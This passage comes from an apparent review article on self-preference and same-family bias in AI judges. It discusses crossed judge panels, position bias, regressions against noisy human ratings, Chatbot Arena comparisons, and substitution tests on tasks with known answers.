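The main run used models compressed to about four bits per weight, which might have distorted their verdicts. In a check at 16-bit precision on 66 prompts, the four smaller judges gave 0.066, with an interval from 0.045 to 0.089. This is almost the same as the main result, but partly by coincidence, because the main result comes from the larger judges. The smaller judges gave 0.046 when compressed. All four family lifts were again positive at 16-bit precision, though Qwen's interval included zero and Llama's began at zero.

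The paper also does not specify which model sizes wrote the answers, though it reports results for both sizes as judges. In one of those runs, judges may therefore have graded their own answers, which would add self-preference to the lift.

The column comparison removes each candidate's average quality, but a judge from the same family could still be better at recognising quality in particular answers. The researchers tested this with a regression that predicts a judge's support for a candidate from whether the two share a family. They then added controls for other explanations one group at a time, including Bradley–Terry strength, similarity of style, length and task type. Sharing a family multiplied the odds of a win by 1.31 without these controls and by 1.35 with all of them.

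Strength estimated from the panel's own verdicts could be biased, so the researchers also used human labels. Three annotators with graduate training in language processing compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The researchers dropped one annotator under criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. Of these, 248 had usable verdicts from all four judges. On those pairs, the same-family coefficient was 0.370 without the human label and 0.382 with it (odds ratios of 1.45 and 1.47).

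If related judges had only been recognising better answers, controlling for the human label should have reduced the coefficient. It did not, but the label is a rough measure of quality. The two annotators had a kappa of only 0.48, and controlling for a label with that much error removes only part of the effect of quality. The 248 pairs also exclude those on which the annotators disagreed, where a judge's taste could matter most.

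### What the lift does to results

The researchers compared the full four-judge panel with one in which a single judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. The outcome differed in 18.5% of comparisons. All-Qwen panels disagreed with the full panel in 22.1% of comparisons, and all-Gemma panels in 58.3%. These figures include every kind of disagreement, and much of Gemma's is due to its position bias. They show how much the choice of judges matters, but not how many results favouritism changed.

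The median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard was 1.09 percentage points, far below the average lift of 6.7. However, a lift of 6.7 points would not necessarily raise a model's leaderboard win rate by the same amount, because the leaderboard compares each model with a fixed opponent.

In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed opponent. The variance of the interaction between judge and system was about a seventieth of the variance between systems. In win rates, that is a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, against 28 for the systems. One judge can easily tell a weak model from a strong one, but it can still reverse the order of two close rivals. More prompts would not prevent this, because they would measure the interaction more precisely without making it smaller.

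### Familiar text

Earlier work had found that AI judges tend to prefer text they can easily predict. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. Awuni and colleagues recorded these probabilities for the first 400 characters of every answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, so the judge gave a typical token about twice the probability when a model from its own family had written it.

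The researchers then added this difference in predictability to their regression. The same-family coefficient fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, and remained distinguishable from zero. Familiarity and favouritism therefore largely overlap, but familiarity does not necessarily cause 61% of the favouritism. In this kind of regression, adding a variable can change a coefficient even if that variable explains none of the original effect.

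A common cause is also possible. Training on similar text could make a relative's answers easier for the judge to predict and, separately, lead the judge to give high scores to the qualities those answers tend to have. Clear writing might also be both easier to predict and better. A causal test would need pairs of equally good answers that differ in how easily the judge can predict them.

### Reversed verdicts

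Position bias also affects the lift. Random inconsistency alone can produce a reversal rate of at most 50%, even when some comparisons are harder than others. Gemma's rate was 78.8% and Yi's was 53.4%, so position must have influenced at least some of their choices. Llama's rate of 47.3% and Qwen's of 42.1% could result from random inconsistency, mild position bias or both.

Counting reversed pairs as ties also shrinks the measured lift. Suppose a judge compares its relative with an equally good rival 100 times, reverses itself on 55 pairs and picks the relative in 27 of the other 45. The relative wins 60% of the stable verdicts, 10 points above an even share. But if each reversed pair counts as half a win, its measured support is (27 + 27.5) / 100 = 54.5%, only 4.5 points above. This dilution probably partly explains why the average lift roughly tripled, to 0.211, when Awuni and colleagues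 kept only the stable pairs.

High reversal rates are less common among newer judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts in 76.2% of pairs for Llama 3 8B but 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found rates of 32.0% for the small Qwen3-1.7B and between 11.7% and 14.7% for MiniMax models. With judges like these, counting reversed pairs as ties would hide much less of the lift.

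### What a positive interaction can mean

A positive interaction can arise either because the judge shares its relative's idea of a good answer or because it favours a relative it recognises. Families seem to have their own standards. Anand found that five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across families as within them, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale. One way to separate the two explanations is to add an unrelated candidate that writes in the family's style, because a judge applying a shared standard would reward that candidate too.

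The interaction also measures each judge only against the rest of the panel. If all the judges overrate one candidate, the excess is counted as that candidate's strength rather than as bias. With two judges, it isn't clear which one is biased. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out tasks for users, compared a Claude Opus 4.8 judge with a GPT-5.5 judge. The Claude judge gave higher scores, and the gap was 0.75 points larger on a 7-point scale when the agent was also a Claude model. Either the Claude judge was generous to Claude agents or the GPT judge was hard on them. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) found a similar pattern with two judges and declined to attribute it to either one.

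In a pairwise panel, other judges' favouritism can make a fair judge look biased. Suppose three judges each give their own family 6 extra points and take 2 from each of the other families, while the fourth judge is fair. The fourth family then gets 2 points less from the other judges than from its own, which shows up as a lift of 2 points. If every judge in Awuni and colleagues' panel took the extra points for its own family evenly from the others, about 2 of Llama's 3.4 points would have come from this effect. *CompanionBench* (2026) reduces the problem by comparing how a judge treats its relatives with how it treats candidates unrelated to any judge on the panel.

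A further complication is that some judges spread their scores widely and others give nearly everyone the same. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models score one another's answers, and their own, from 1 to 10 on the question set that Zheng and colleagues built. Subtracting the row and column means from the published averages leaves these interactions:

| Judge | With its own answers | Highest with another candidate |
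|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.15 | +0.27 (Llama) |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.61 | +0.11 (Gemini) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.35 | +0.23 (Claude) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.33 | +0.36 (Gemini) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.27 | +0.69 (Qwen) |

All five judges appear to favour themselves, but most of this could arise without favouritism. Qwen was the weakest candidate, and as a judge it gave every candidate about 8, so its score for itself looks generous next to the 6 or 7 it got from other judges. The three strongest candidates also spread their scores most widely as judges, so they gave high scores to strong answers in general, including their own. Claude's interaction with Gemini was slightly larger than its interaction with itself. GPT-5.2 is the clearest case of self-preference, since its interaction with itself was much larger than its interaction with any other candidate.

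The same problem could affect Awuni and colleagues' results, because a judge that often reverses its verdicts gives every family a score close to 0.5. If each judge's spread is proportional to its share of stable verdicts, the problem would account for only about 1 of the 6.7 points.

When judges give absolute scores, researchers can rescale each judge's scores to a common spread before comparing them. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) did this for four judges grading how AI agents handled customers' complaints. Every judge still gave its largest advantage to its own family. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much smaller for GPT-5. However, the judges' own models were among the agents, so these figures combine self-preference with same-family preference. Rescaling also cannot help with a judge like Qwen 2.5 7B, whose five average scores differed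 by no more than their margins of error.

### Newer models

Awuni and colleagues used English prompts and open-weight models that developers have since replaced. None of the tasks had answers that a program could check, such as mathematics or code, where a judge's preference for models from its own family might be correct.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* tested much newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The two judges in a family ranked that family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did.

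Although the family figure includes each judge's verdict on its own answer, self-preference is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Half of the same-family verdicts concern an answer by the other model in the family. If judges gave those answers no extra credit, the family figure would be about 0.61, half of 1.22. To reach 1.27, judges must have ranked the other model's answer about 1.2 places higher than outsiders did, and their own about 1.4 places higher. This calculation assumes that the study gave both kinds of verdict equal weight. It cannot show whether the answers deserved the extra credit, and the physicians assigned to review them blind had not yet finished.

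## Comparing AI judges with human ratings and votes

A crossed panel cannot show whether models related to a judge deserve the extra credit it gives them. Human ratings can help settle this, but how much they help depends on their accuracy and on whether people and AI judges value the same things.

### A regression on human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts, which asked open-ended questions or requested summaries. The same nine models then graded all 5,364 answers. Three trained raters also scored each answer for helpfulness, completeness, conciseness, factual correctness, sound reasoning and faithfulness to the source text. The average of the three ratings served as the reference score in this regression:

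judge's score = α + δ(*judge*) + β(*judge*) × human score + γ(*judge*) × own + λ(*family*) × relative + η(*quality*) + error

- α is a constant, and δ is the judge's leniency.
- β is the judge's sensitivity to the human score. It is 1 if the judge's score rises by a full point whenever the human score does, and 0 if the two are unrelated.
- "Own" equals 1 when the judge wrote the answer, so γ measures self-preference.
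- "Relative" equals 1 when another model in the judge's family wrote the answer, so λ measures same-family preference. The judge's own answers do not count here, which keeps the two preferences apart.
- η allows AI judges to be more generous than people about some of the six qualities, such as conciseness.

In the paper's illustration, a judge has a β of 0.8 and a γ of 0.25, with the constant terms set to zero. If people rate an answer 0.5, this judge rates it 0.40 when another model wrote it and 0.65 when the judge wrote it.

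The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and the results differed by family.

| Family | Judge's treatment of its own answers | Judge's treatment of its family's other models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (3.5 Turbo, 4o) | Extra credit | Extra credit |
| Claude (2, 3 Sonnet, 3.5 Sonnet) | Extra credit from 3.5 Sonnet, almost none from the others | Extra credit |
| Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | Less credit from 8B, little difference from 70B | No clear difference |
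| Mistral (7B, Large) | Little difference | No clear difference |

The self-preference was around 0.02 points, on a scale where most models' average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. That is small, but about the size of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it could change which of them came first. Llama 3 8B graded itself harshly, largely on faithfulness. Human raters saw little difference in faithfulness between the models, while the Llama judges gave low scores, especially to their own answers.

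### What noisy ratings leave behind

The regression can remove differences in quality only as well as the human scores measure them. The reliability of those scores is the share of their variation that comes from real differences in quality. The rest is noise, such as a rater missing an error. Noise makes the regression underestimate β, so it removes too little of the quality gap between the judge's own answers and everyone else's. The remainder looks like self-preference:

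false bias = slope × true quality gap × (1 − reliability)

Suppose a fair judge has a slope of 0.8 and writes answers that are 0.3 points better than other models' answers. It will score its own answers 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 points higher, entirely because they are better. If the human scores have a reliability of 0.5, the regression estimates a slope of 0.4 and attributes only 0.12 points to quality. It wrongly attributes the other 0.12 points to self-preference. Collecting more answers makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it. If the judge's answers were 0.3 points worse than the others, the false bias would be −0.12, and a fair judge would appear to underrate its own answers.

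A reliability of 0.5 is realistic here. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance much as kappa does, averaged 0.28 across the six qualities. If alpha approximates the reliability of one rater, the standard formula for averaging three raters gives 3 × 0.28 / (1 + 2 × 0.28) = 0.54. The same calculation gives 0.73 for helpfulness and 0.35 for conciseness. All three raters agreed on 81% of ratings, so carelessness does not explain the low alpha. Most answers got high marks, which left little real variation for the raters to detect.

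With a slope of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.5, a true quality gap of 0.05 would produce a false bias of 0.02, as large as the effect Spiliopoulou and colleagues found. The direction of several results also fits this explanation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both strong models, appeared to favour themselves, while Llama 3 8B, one of the two weakest, appeared to do the opposite. GPT-3.5 Turbo fits less well because it also favoured itself, despite being older and weaker.

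Noise in the human ratings probably does not explain all of the self-preference. When the researchers removed the answers of the two weakest models, which narrowed the differences in quality, self-preference fell slightly for every judge but remained clear for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The pattern also held when they replaced the human scores with averages from AI judges. They acknowledge that noisy ratings can inflate their estimates, but they did not use the three ratings per answer to estimate reliability and correct the slope, so the size of the bias remains uncertain. The human labels that Awuni and colleagues added to their crossed panel have the same weakness.

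The regression also assumes that people and AI judges share any other preferences, such as a preference for long answers. If only the judge prefers long answers, and its own answers are long, that preference will look like self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for length and their estimates barely changed, but they could not control for every aspect of style.

### Five recent judges and 4,000 votes

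Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects far more human judgments than a team of hired raters could supply. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Each contest is called a battle.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, used 4,000 battles from 2025 between nine systems from five providers. In each battle, the voter had picked a winner. Five newer models judged every battle with the answers in both orders, and a judge's verdict counted as a tie if its winner changed with the order. None of the judges had written any of the answers, so the study measures favouritism towards other models from the same provider, not self-preference.

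The researchers used Kendall's τ to compare each judge's ranking of the nine systems with the voters' ranking. Kendall's τ is the share of the 36 pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Judge | Kappa with individual votes | Kendall's τ with the voters' ranking | Pairs in the opposite order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 |
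| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 |

Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim predicted that judges would often disagree with individual votes but still rank the systems much as voters did, with a median τ above 0.8. The actual median was 0.667. A majority vote of all five judges reached 0.778, lower than the two best individual judges. With only nine systems, a few swapped pairs change τ a lot, so small differences between judges mean little.

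The researchers measured provider preference using battles in which exactly one answer came from a given provider. For each judge, they subtracted the provider's share of wins among voters from its share under the judge, counting a tie as half a win. The table shows these differences in percentage points. The last column shows the judge's difference for its own provider minus its average difference for the other four.

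| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba | Own provider minus the others (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 | +17.3 (14.1 to 21.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 | +12.9 (9.8 to 16.3) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 | −13.6 (−16.7 to −10.5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 | −3.9 (−8.2 to 0.3) |
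| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 | +19.3 (16.1 to 22.4) |

Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Flash-Lite all appear to favour their own provider. Haiku 4.5 appears to mark its own provider down, and Luna shows no clear preference for OpenAI but a large one for Anthropic.

Part of this pattern can arise without favouritism, because individual votes are noisy. A judge that shares the voters' taste but applies it more consistently will exaggerate their preferences. Suppose a Google system writes the answer most people would prefer in 70 of 100 battles, but each voter picks the more popular answer only 80% of the time. Google then wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the votes. A judge that always picked the more popular answer would give Google 70% and would seem to favour it by 8 points.

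Voters ranked a Google system first, two OpenAI systems next and the three Claude systems last. Haiku and Flash-Lite, the judges closest to the voters' ranking, rated Google and OpenAI higher than the voters did and Anthropic lower, as would judges who shared the voters' preferences but applied them more consistently. Haiku is unrelated to Google but still gave it 12.6 extra points, compared with 15.5 from Flash-Lite, so most of Flash-Lite's apparent favouritism probably has little to do with its provider.

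The same explanation doesn't work for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Judges that shared the voters' taste but applied it more consistently would have rated the Claude systems lower than the voters did, but these two rated them higher. Both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of nine, whereas voters ranked it seventh. Their taste differs from the voters' in a way that benefits Anthropic. However, Luna gave the Claude systems more than twice as much extra credit as Opus 5.5 did, so a judge need not be related to Claude to prefer its answers to those that voters chose.

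### Adding unrelated judges to the comparison

Comparing Flash-Lite with Haiku on Google's answers is the kind of column comparison a crossed panel allows. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) built this comparison into their measure in *PRIMEAPE*. They collected 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with one annotator's verdict on each pair. For every judge and related model, they calculated how much more often the judge preferred that model's answers than the annotators did. They then subtracted the same excess for six unrelated judges.

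If all the judges give valid verdicts on the same pairs, the human verdicts cancel out of this calculation. The result is then just the gap between the related judge and the unrelated ones, and it does not show which of them is closer to the annotators.

Nine of the twelve combinations gave positive gaps of 5.2 to 11.0 points. In two of the twelve, the judge graded its own answers. The other ten measure only same-family preference and average 4.4 points, somewhat below the 6.7 that Awuni and colleagues found. These ten gaps vary widely. GPT-5 favoured GPT-4's answers by 11.0 points, while GPT-4o mini marked them down by 7.0.

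Position bias in some of the unrelated judges may also have affected these gaps, as it can in a crossed panel. When shown each pair of answers in both orders, Qwen 2.5 7B chose the first answer both times in 46% of cases.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used a similar subtraction and found no family preference. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Sarvam families answered the same questions. The extra score that judges gave to models from their own family ranged from −0.035 to +0.028 standard deviations, and randomly reassigning the judges often produced gaps at least as large (*p* from 0.58 to 0.95). The study covered only three families, but its result further suggests that same-family preference varies with the judges and the task.

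### Repeating a result with another provider's judge

People without human labels often check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this check on the 23 pairs of systems that had a clear winner in the votes. They used one inexpensive judge from each provider (Haiku 4.5, Luna and Flash-Lite) and accepted a repeated result only if both judges found the same clear winner.

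| Judge or judges | Pairs with a clear result | Results that matched the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 |

On average, 80% of the single judges' results matched the voters, compared with 90% of the results that a second judge repeated. The whole gain came from discarding Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite gained nothing from checking each other, because each made only one mistake, and it was the same one. Any check that involved Luna left 15 of the 23 comparisons without a result. Without human labels, a user could not tell whether two agreeing judges were like Haiku and Flash-Lite or included one like Luna.

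Luna may be a better judge than these results suggest. Providers offer different controls, so the five judges did not use equal amounts of reasoning. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, while Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 ran at low effort. Han and Kim can't say whether the setting or the model caused Luna's low agreement with the voters. Haiku also ran without reasoning and matched the voters well, so turning reasoning off doesn't always lead to low agreement. The researchers had planned to include an open-weight model as a sixth judge, but dropped it for practical reasons after seeing the Anthropic judges' results.

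Collecting more verdicts from an unsuitable judge did not make up for the choice of judge. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to identify the voters' winner reliably in 22 of 23 pairs, while in 8 pairs it took 50 or more human votes to do so. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet 5.5 could not reliably identify the winner in 6 pairs, Opus 5.5 in 8 and Luna in 16.

### When AI judges agree with one another and not with voters

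The three inexpensive judges all picked a winner in 2,351 battles, and all three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of these. If their disagreements were independent, their individual rates would predict 3.5%. Either a shared bias or mistaken votes would produce this result. Each battle has only one vote, so if 15% of voters chose an answer that nearly everyone else would reject, three perfect judges would all disagree with the voter in 15% of battles. Han and Kim therefore do not treat the figure as evidence that the judges share errors.

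A larger set of judges showed a similar pattern. *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 2026), published on 30 September by the company that runs the voting site, reports that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than human voters do. Taken literally, this means that a model whose answers won 30% of its battles among voters would pick them in 51%. According to Han and Kim, twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026, and most of them favoured answers by sibling models as well as their own.

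This comparison with voters, like Han and Kim's, can confuse favouritism with judging more consistently than voters do. If the twelve judges were also strong candidates, noisy votes would understate how often their answers deserved to win. The 70% figure is therefore good evidence that the choice of judge matters, but it probably doesn't measure self-preference alone.

The twelve judges also agreed with one another much more than with the voters. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Random voting errors can explain only part of this disagreement. For its AutoEval product, Arena trained a model on millions of its votes, and it reports that the model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. No model can learn to predict random errors, so voters must have some consistent preferences that general-purpose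 judges miss or do not share.

### Other AI models as the reference

Some researchers use AI judges instead of people to supply the reference score. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, averaged the verdicts of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which they called gold judges. They then tested models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, which were not among the gold judges. Each test paired two models, and both judged their own answers against the other's. The measure was

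self-preference = win rate the judge gives itself − win rate the gold judges give it

Qwen 2.5 72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B. The gold judges gave it 54.5%, so by this measure Qwen slightly undervalued its own answers, even though it put its win rate above 50%. Llama gave itself 50.0% and the gold judges gave it 45.5%, a self-preference of 4.5 points.

The researchers concluded that larger models favour themselves less, but their measure does not separate favouritism from poor judgment. In one test, the untuned version of Llama 3.1 8B gave itself 49.5% of wins against the 70B version, while the gold judges gave it 27.9%. The difference of 21.6 points counts as strong self-preference, but a judge that chose at random would have given itself 50% and scored almost the same. Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the smallest model tested, had a self-preference of 41.7 points against Llama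 3.1 70B. It could have reached that figure by guessing if the gold judges gave it about 8% of wins. The regression that Spiliopoulou and colleagues used is less affected by this problem because it estimates how closely each judge follows the reference score.

A more basic problem is circularity. Chen and colleagues assume that the gold judges' biases are small or cancel out when averaged. This assumption is reasonable for tastes that differ from judge to judge, but averaging does not remove a taste they all share. If a judge adds 10 points to answers in its own style and the gold judges add 6 for the same style, the measure shows a self-preference of only 4 points. If the gold judges dislike the style, the measure exaggerates the bias instead.

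To check the gold judges, the researchers collected human verdicts on answers to 100 prompts from three pairs of models. People agreed with the gold judges on 74% of the samples, and the win rates differed by at most 3 points. These results support using gold judges to compare these models' overall win rates, but they are weaker evidence that the judges' verdicts on particular answers are free of shared preferences. In the PRIMEAPE data, the five best judges had an average kappa of 0.46 with one another but only 0.28 with the annotators. When one of the five disagreed with the annotator, another also disagreed on 69% of the same comparisons, compared with an overall disagreement rate of 38%.

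Choosing reference judges from different families may not solve this problem. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges from the same family agreed about as much (kappa 0.30) as judges from different families (kappa 0.29). When Spiliopoulou and colleagues used AI judges as a reference, they used all the judges from one family and excluded that family's verdicts and answers from the rest of the analysis. This prevents a judge from helping to set the standard it is tested against, but it does not remove any preference that all the families share.

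### Whether voters' taste is the right standard

Calling an AI judge biased because it disagrees with human votes assumes that the voters are right. They are right by definition if a leaderboard is meant to predict which answers users will like, but they may be wrong about which answers are most accurate, because a plausible error can win a vote. In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account as well as votes, which suggests that the company does not think votes measure accuracy well enough on their own.

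In Han and Kim's study, the larger Anthropic judges agreed less with voters than Haiku did. The researchers suggest this may be because larger models give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but they did not test this. If they are right, some of the extra credit that Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gave to Claude systems was deserved. The unrelated judges differed too much to resolve the question. Luna rated the Claude systems much higher than voters did, and Flash-Lite rated them much lower.

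A judge can also disagree with voters without showing favouritism, if it gives related and unrelated models the same credit for a style that voters like less. The effect is the same, though, for a developer whose model loses places on a leaderboard.

Judges favour related models more on some criteria than on others. In PRIMEAPE, this preference averaged 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for naturalness, but only 1.7 for safety. This fits the idea that related models share tastes, since people disagree more about what sounds natural than about what is harmful. But in the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed more self-preference on factual correctness than on the other qualities, and taste should matter least for correctness. One possible reason is that a model with a false belief will state it in an answer and then accept it as true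 when judging. Tasks with known answers can expose such errors, which bear on whether self-preference is harmful or deserved, a question Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) examine in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*

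## Tasks with known answers and matched substitute answers

A program can check some answers without relying on anyone's opinion. It can compare a mathematical result with the known solution, match a multiple-choice answer against the answer key, or run code against tests. If a judge prefers its own answer on such a task, researchers can check whether that answer was correct.

### Deserved and undeserved preference

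When a judge compares its own answer with another model's, checking both against the known answer shows which is better only if exactly one is correct. In those cases, the judge's preference for its own answer is deserved if that answer is correct and undeserved if it is wrong.

Chen and colleagues (not the team that used gold judges) measured both kinds in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, revised in December 2025. They tested 11 judges from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, all released in 2024. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The tasks were 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and the MBPP+ programming problems. Judges saw each pair in both orders and gave a verdict without reasoning first.

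The researchers calculated two figures from the comparisons with exactly one correct answer:

deserved share = correct choices of its own answer / all choices of its own answer

undeserved rate = choices of its own wrong answer / comparisons in which only the other model was correct

| Judge | Deserved share: maths, MMLU, code (%) | Undeserved rate: maths, MMLU, code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.8, 33.3, 53.4 | 32.7, 30.1, 44.4 |
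| Gemma 2 27B | 81.2, 69.1, 86.8 | 63.6, 46.9, 39.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6, 88.8, 81.0 | 34.3, 73.4, 44.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 97.3, 84.1, 85.1 | 86.2, 73.5, 62.7 |

When the strongest models preferred their own answers, they were usually right. But when Qwen 2.5 72B was wrong and its rival was right, it still chose its own answer most of the time. Both can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong when its rival is right. Suppose a judge always picks its own answer, and that answer is correct in 95 of every 100 comparisons where only one answer is right. Its deserved share is 95%, but its undeserved rate is 100% because it also picks itself in all five comparisons where the rival is right.

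Qwen 2.5 72B came close to this on mathematics against Llama 3.2 1B, with a deserved share of 98.6% and an undeserved rate of 100%. A high deserved share therefore shows that a judge writes better answers than its rivals, but not that it judges them fairly. Against GPT-4o, a much stronger rival, Qwen's deserved share on MMLU was only 45.0%.

The undeserved rates also need caution. Qwen's 86.2% on mathematics is the unweighted average of its rates against seven rivals: 53.3% against GPT-4o, 50.0% against Mistral Small and 100% against each of the other five. Those five seldom solve a problem that Qwen gets wrong, so the average gives a lot of weight to a few comparisons.

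The two measures also appear to treat ties differently. On mathematics, Qwen 2.5 3B has a deserved share of 100% against Llama 3.2 1B, which would mean it never chose its own wrong answer, but its undeserved rate is 72.7%. The difference matters most for weak judges, which declared many ties.

### Replacing the judge's wrong answer

A judge that could not solve a question may also be bad at grading it, whoever wrote the answers, and guessing alone would give an undeserved rate of 50%. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, raised this objection and designed a test to deal with it:

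1. Take a question that the judge answered wrongly and a reference model answered correctly.
2. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, keep the reference model's answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for the substitute.
4. Subtract the probability for the substitute from the probability for the judge's own answer.

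If several other models also got the question wrong, the researchers average the judge's votes over all of their answers. If a judge votes for its own wrong answers 60% of the time and for the substitutes 55% of the time, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference. The 55% is how often the judge fails to spot a wrong answer when it has no answer of its own to favour.

Because both votes concern the same question, its difficulty largely cancels out. The researchers then apply a paired *t*-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error:

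*t* = mean difference / √(variance of the differences / *N*)

Here *N* is the number of wrong answers the judge gave. A large positive *t* means the judge's extra support for itself is unlikely to be due to chance.

For open-ended tasks, an answer counts as "wrong" if other AI models, such as the gold judges from the earlier study, picked the reference model's answer over it. The substitute must also be wrong by this test.

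### The preference that remains

Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to four earlier experiments, including the one by Chen and colleagues. They used 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

When judging MMLU answers, Qwen 2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 42.7% of the time. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves a difference of 19.3 percentage points. The table gives the same breakdown for other judges. AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended requests, and XSum is a set of news articles to summarise.

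| Judge and task | Votes for its own wrong answers (%) | Votes for substitutes (%) | Difference (points) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5 | 20.6 | +22.9 | 324 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, maths | 54.1 | 34.1 | +20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0 | 42.7 | +19.3 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5 | 35.2 | +0.3 | 145 |
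| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 21.4 | 25.2 | −3.8 | 50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 | 210 |
| GPT-4, XSum | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 | 104 |

A judge that guesses drops from 50% to zero despite having no bias, so the 10.4% does not mean that nine tenths of a real bias disappeared. The figure matches the plain average of the published results for 50 combinations of judge and task, leaving out four on news summaries. That average hides large differences between judges, because those that favoured other models partly offset those that favoured themselves. It also counts a result from 20 wrong answers as much as one from 2,000.

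Self-preference persisted mostly in the stronger judges. On MMLU, all five Qwen 2.5 models still showed a significant preference, which rose from 2.8 points in the 3B model to 19.3 in the 72B. On questions about common misconceptions, the three judges tested still showed preferences of between 9.1 and 12.3 points. Results for the strongest judges are the least precise because those judges make few mistakes.

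The test depends on the substitutes being about as bad as the answers they replace. Roytburg and colleagues found that the judges' win rates and those of their substitutes were strongly correlated (0.85), but this doesn't guarantee a match on every question. GPT-4's substitutes came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. These models' summaries may have lost to the reference by a smaller margin than GPT-4's did, which would explain why GPT-4 seemed to mark itself down.

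A judge's own mistakes can also affect the test. If the judge wrongly answered B and the substitute answer is C, which is also wrong, the judge may vote for the substitute less often only because it contradicts the judge's own answer.

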